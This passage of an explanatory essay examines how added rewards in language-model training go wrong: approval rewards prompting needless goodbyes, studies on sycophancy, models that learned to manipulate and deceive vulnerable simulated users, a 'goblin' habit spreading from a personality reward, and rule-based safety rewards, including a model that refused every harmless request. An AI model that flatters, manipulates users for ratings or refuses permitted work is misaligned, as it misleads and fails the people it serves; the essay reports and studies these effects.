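|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models trained for hearts were more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At a weight of 0.3, the model sometimes said goodbye in consecutive replies to a user typing gibberish.

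Han and colleagues describe the 28 per cent gain as maintaining helpfulness and safety, which seems inconsistent with a 16 per cent fall in the helpfulness score. They also used a separate set of prompts for each of the three rewards instead of adding the rewards together for each response, so no helpfulness reward counted against a needless goodbye on the prompts used for hearts. As a remedy, they suggest a form of gating in which the heart reward would count only if the helpfulness score was high.

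Users' approval displaced helpfulness in the experiment, but the experiment didn't measure whether the model agreed with false claims. HH prolonged conversations too much, while Meta's model said goodbye too readily. A model may learn different behaviour from approval depending on when users tend to click the button.

An average over all users can also hide harm to a few of them. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

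### How far people reward agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people chose between responses. They used a language model to judge whether the preferred response was more or less agreeable than the rejected one. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers made the choices, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of cases and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries.

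These gaps are modest, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is probably the most similar of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, since ordinary users judge the responses. Human feedback may therefore favour sycophancy only weakly in general, but more strongly when users rate responses about their own lives.

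Memory may also worsen sycophancy. OpenAI had seen this in some cases, but had no evidence that it happened broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, though the users and questions were synthetic.

People can also prefer advice that makes them behave worse. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments with 2,405 participants by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science*. Validating advice made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. The paper also describes an experiment in which training five models to sound warmer raised their error rates on consequential tasks by 10 to 30 percentage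 points. The models' scores on standard benchmarks held up, so GPT-4o's good test results could plausibly coexist with sycophancy.

### Where the goblins came from

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The model was using these creatures in its metaphors. The increase didn't look alarming at first, but it was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated.

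ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

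OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. The comparison can't show whether the words themselves or the playful writing around them raised the score, but training would have made the words more common either way.

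### Why the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions.

In the corridor, a learner can store a separate choice for each cell, so a reward in one cell needn't affect behaviour in an unrelated one. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training that makes "goblin" more likely under the Nerdy instructions can also make it more likely under other instructions, unless the model learns to tell them apart.

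Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1 per cent of Nerdy responses and 0.01 per cent of others. If training adds 1.1 to the score that softmax turns into the word's probability in both cases, the rates roughly triple, to 3 per cent and 0.03 per cent. Such a change would produce the equal proportional rise that OpenAI saw, although it has not shown that this was the mechanism.

Training would correct the spread if other rewards penalised goblins in ordinary answers. But an occasional goblin doesn't make an answer wrong or unsafe, so those rewards may have been nearly the same with or without one.

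The habit also spread through training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. It found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model that learns from these examples can pick up the habit without receiving the Nerdy reward.

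OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception when they are clearly relevant.

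OpenAI has more specific evidence about the Nerdy reward's role than about thumbs ratings, because it compared the reward's scores for outputs with and without the creatures. But it has not reported training a model without that reward, and it says only that the evidence suggests the spread occurred.

OpenAI blames the GPT-4o problem on the balance between rewards. If the primary signal penalised flattery, a small enough weight on thumbs ratings would have kept honest replies ahead. For goblins, the fault was in the Nerdy reward itself. If no other reward favoured or penalised them, any positive weight on the Nerdy reward favoured a goblin. A lower weight might have slowed the habit's growth without reversing it. Removing the reward did not remove the examples it had helped to produce, so OpenAI had to filter those too.

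### Fitting the weights to a ranking

Before either case, OpenAI had published a systematic way to set the weights on added rewards. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) started with a reward model trained only on how helpful people found responses. They wanted the language model to refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones.

They broke the desired behaviour into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a response. These probabilities, and others derived from them, are the features f₁, f₂ and so on. The total reward is

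helpfulness score + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by the rules. For a dangerous request, an ideal refusal ranks first, followed by flawed refusals, and a response that provides the dangerous content ranks last. For every pair in which one response should beat another, the fitting procedure tries to reduce

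max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

This is a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. Suppose a user asks for malware, and the helpfulness model scores working code at 3 and a polite refusal at 1. The loss is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Adding a weight of 1.5 for refusing and −1.5 for dangerous content raises the refusal to 2.5 and lowers the code to 1.5, so the loss is zero.

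A larger lead brings no further benefit, and the procedure also penalises large weights. It therefore favours weights just large enough to enforce the ranking, whatever scale the helpfulness model uses. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Before any reinforcement learning, engineers can check on new examples how often the total reward ranks a worse response above the ideal one.

The table gives results from people who judged the trained models' responses without knowing which model wrote them. F1 combines the two percentages into one score.

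| Training | No unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based rewards clearly improved on human safety ratings by F1 score, but their lead over helpfulness alone is small given standard errors of about 0.7 and 0.8. F1 also implies a relative weight for unsafe responses and needless refusals. If dangerous and harmless requests are equally common, and an unsafe response is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model trained on human safety ratings does better.

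Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for one with disallowed content, and then multiplied those weights by ten. Hand-set weights generally led to more needless refusals than fitted ones. Training with the larger weights was about as safe as training on human ratings and led to far fewer needless refusals.

The first model trained with human ratings refused every harmless request in the test, because the ratings contained too few low-scoring refusals. Safety examples made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's data but, as with the Nerdy personality, a small share of the training had a much wider effect.

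The quality of a fitted weight depends on the comparisons used to fit it. The method needs explicit rules, and Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. The ranking also covers only the responses that engineers thought to generate, and reinforcement learning may find others.

OpenAI hasn't said how it set the weights for GPT-4o. Before training, it could have tested whether the combined reward favoured flattery by using a set of comparisons that ranked honest replies above flattering ones. It already had a written principle against sycophancy on which to base these comparisons. It had no such reason to compare answers with and without goblins until goblins had appeared in ChatGPT's answers.
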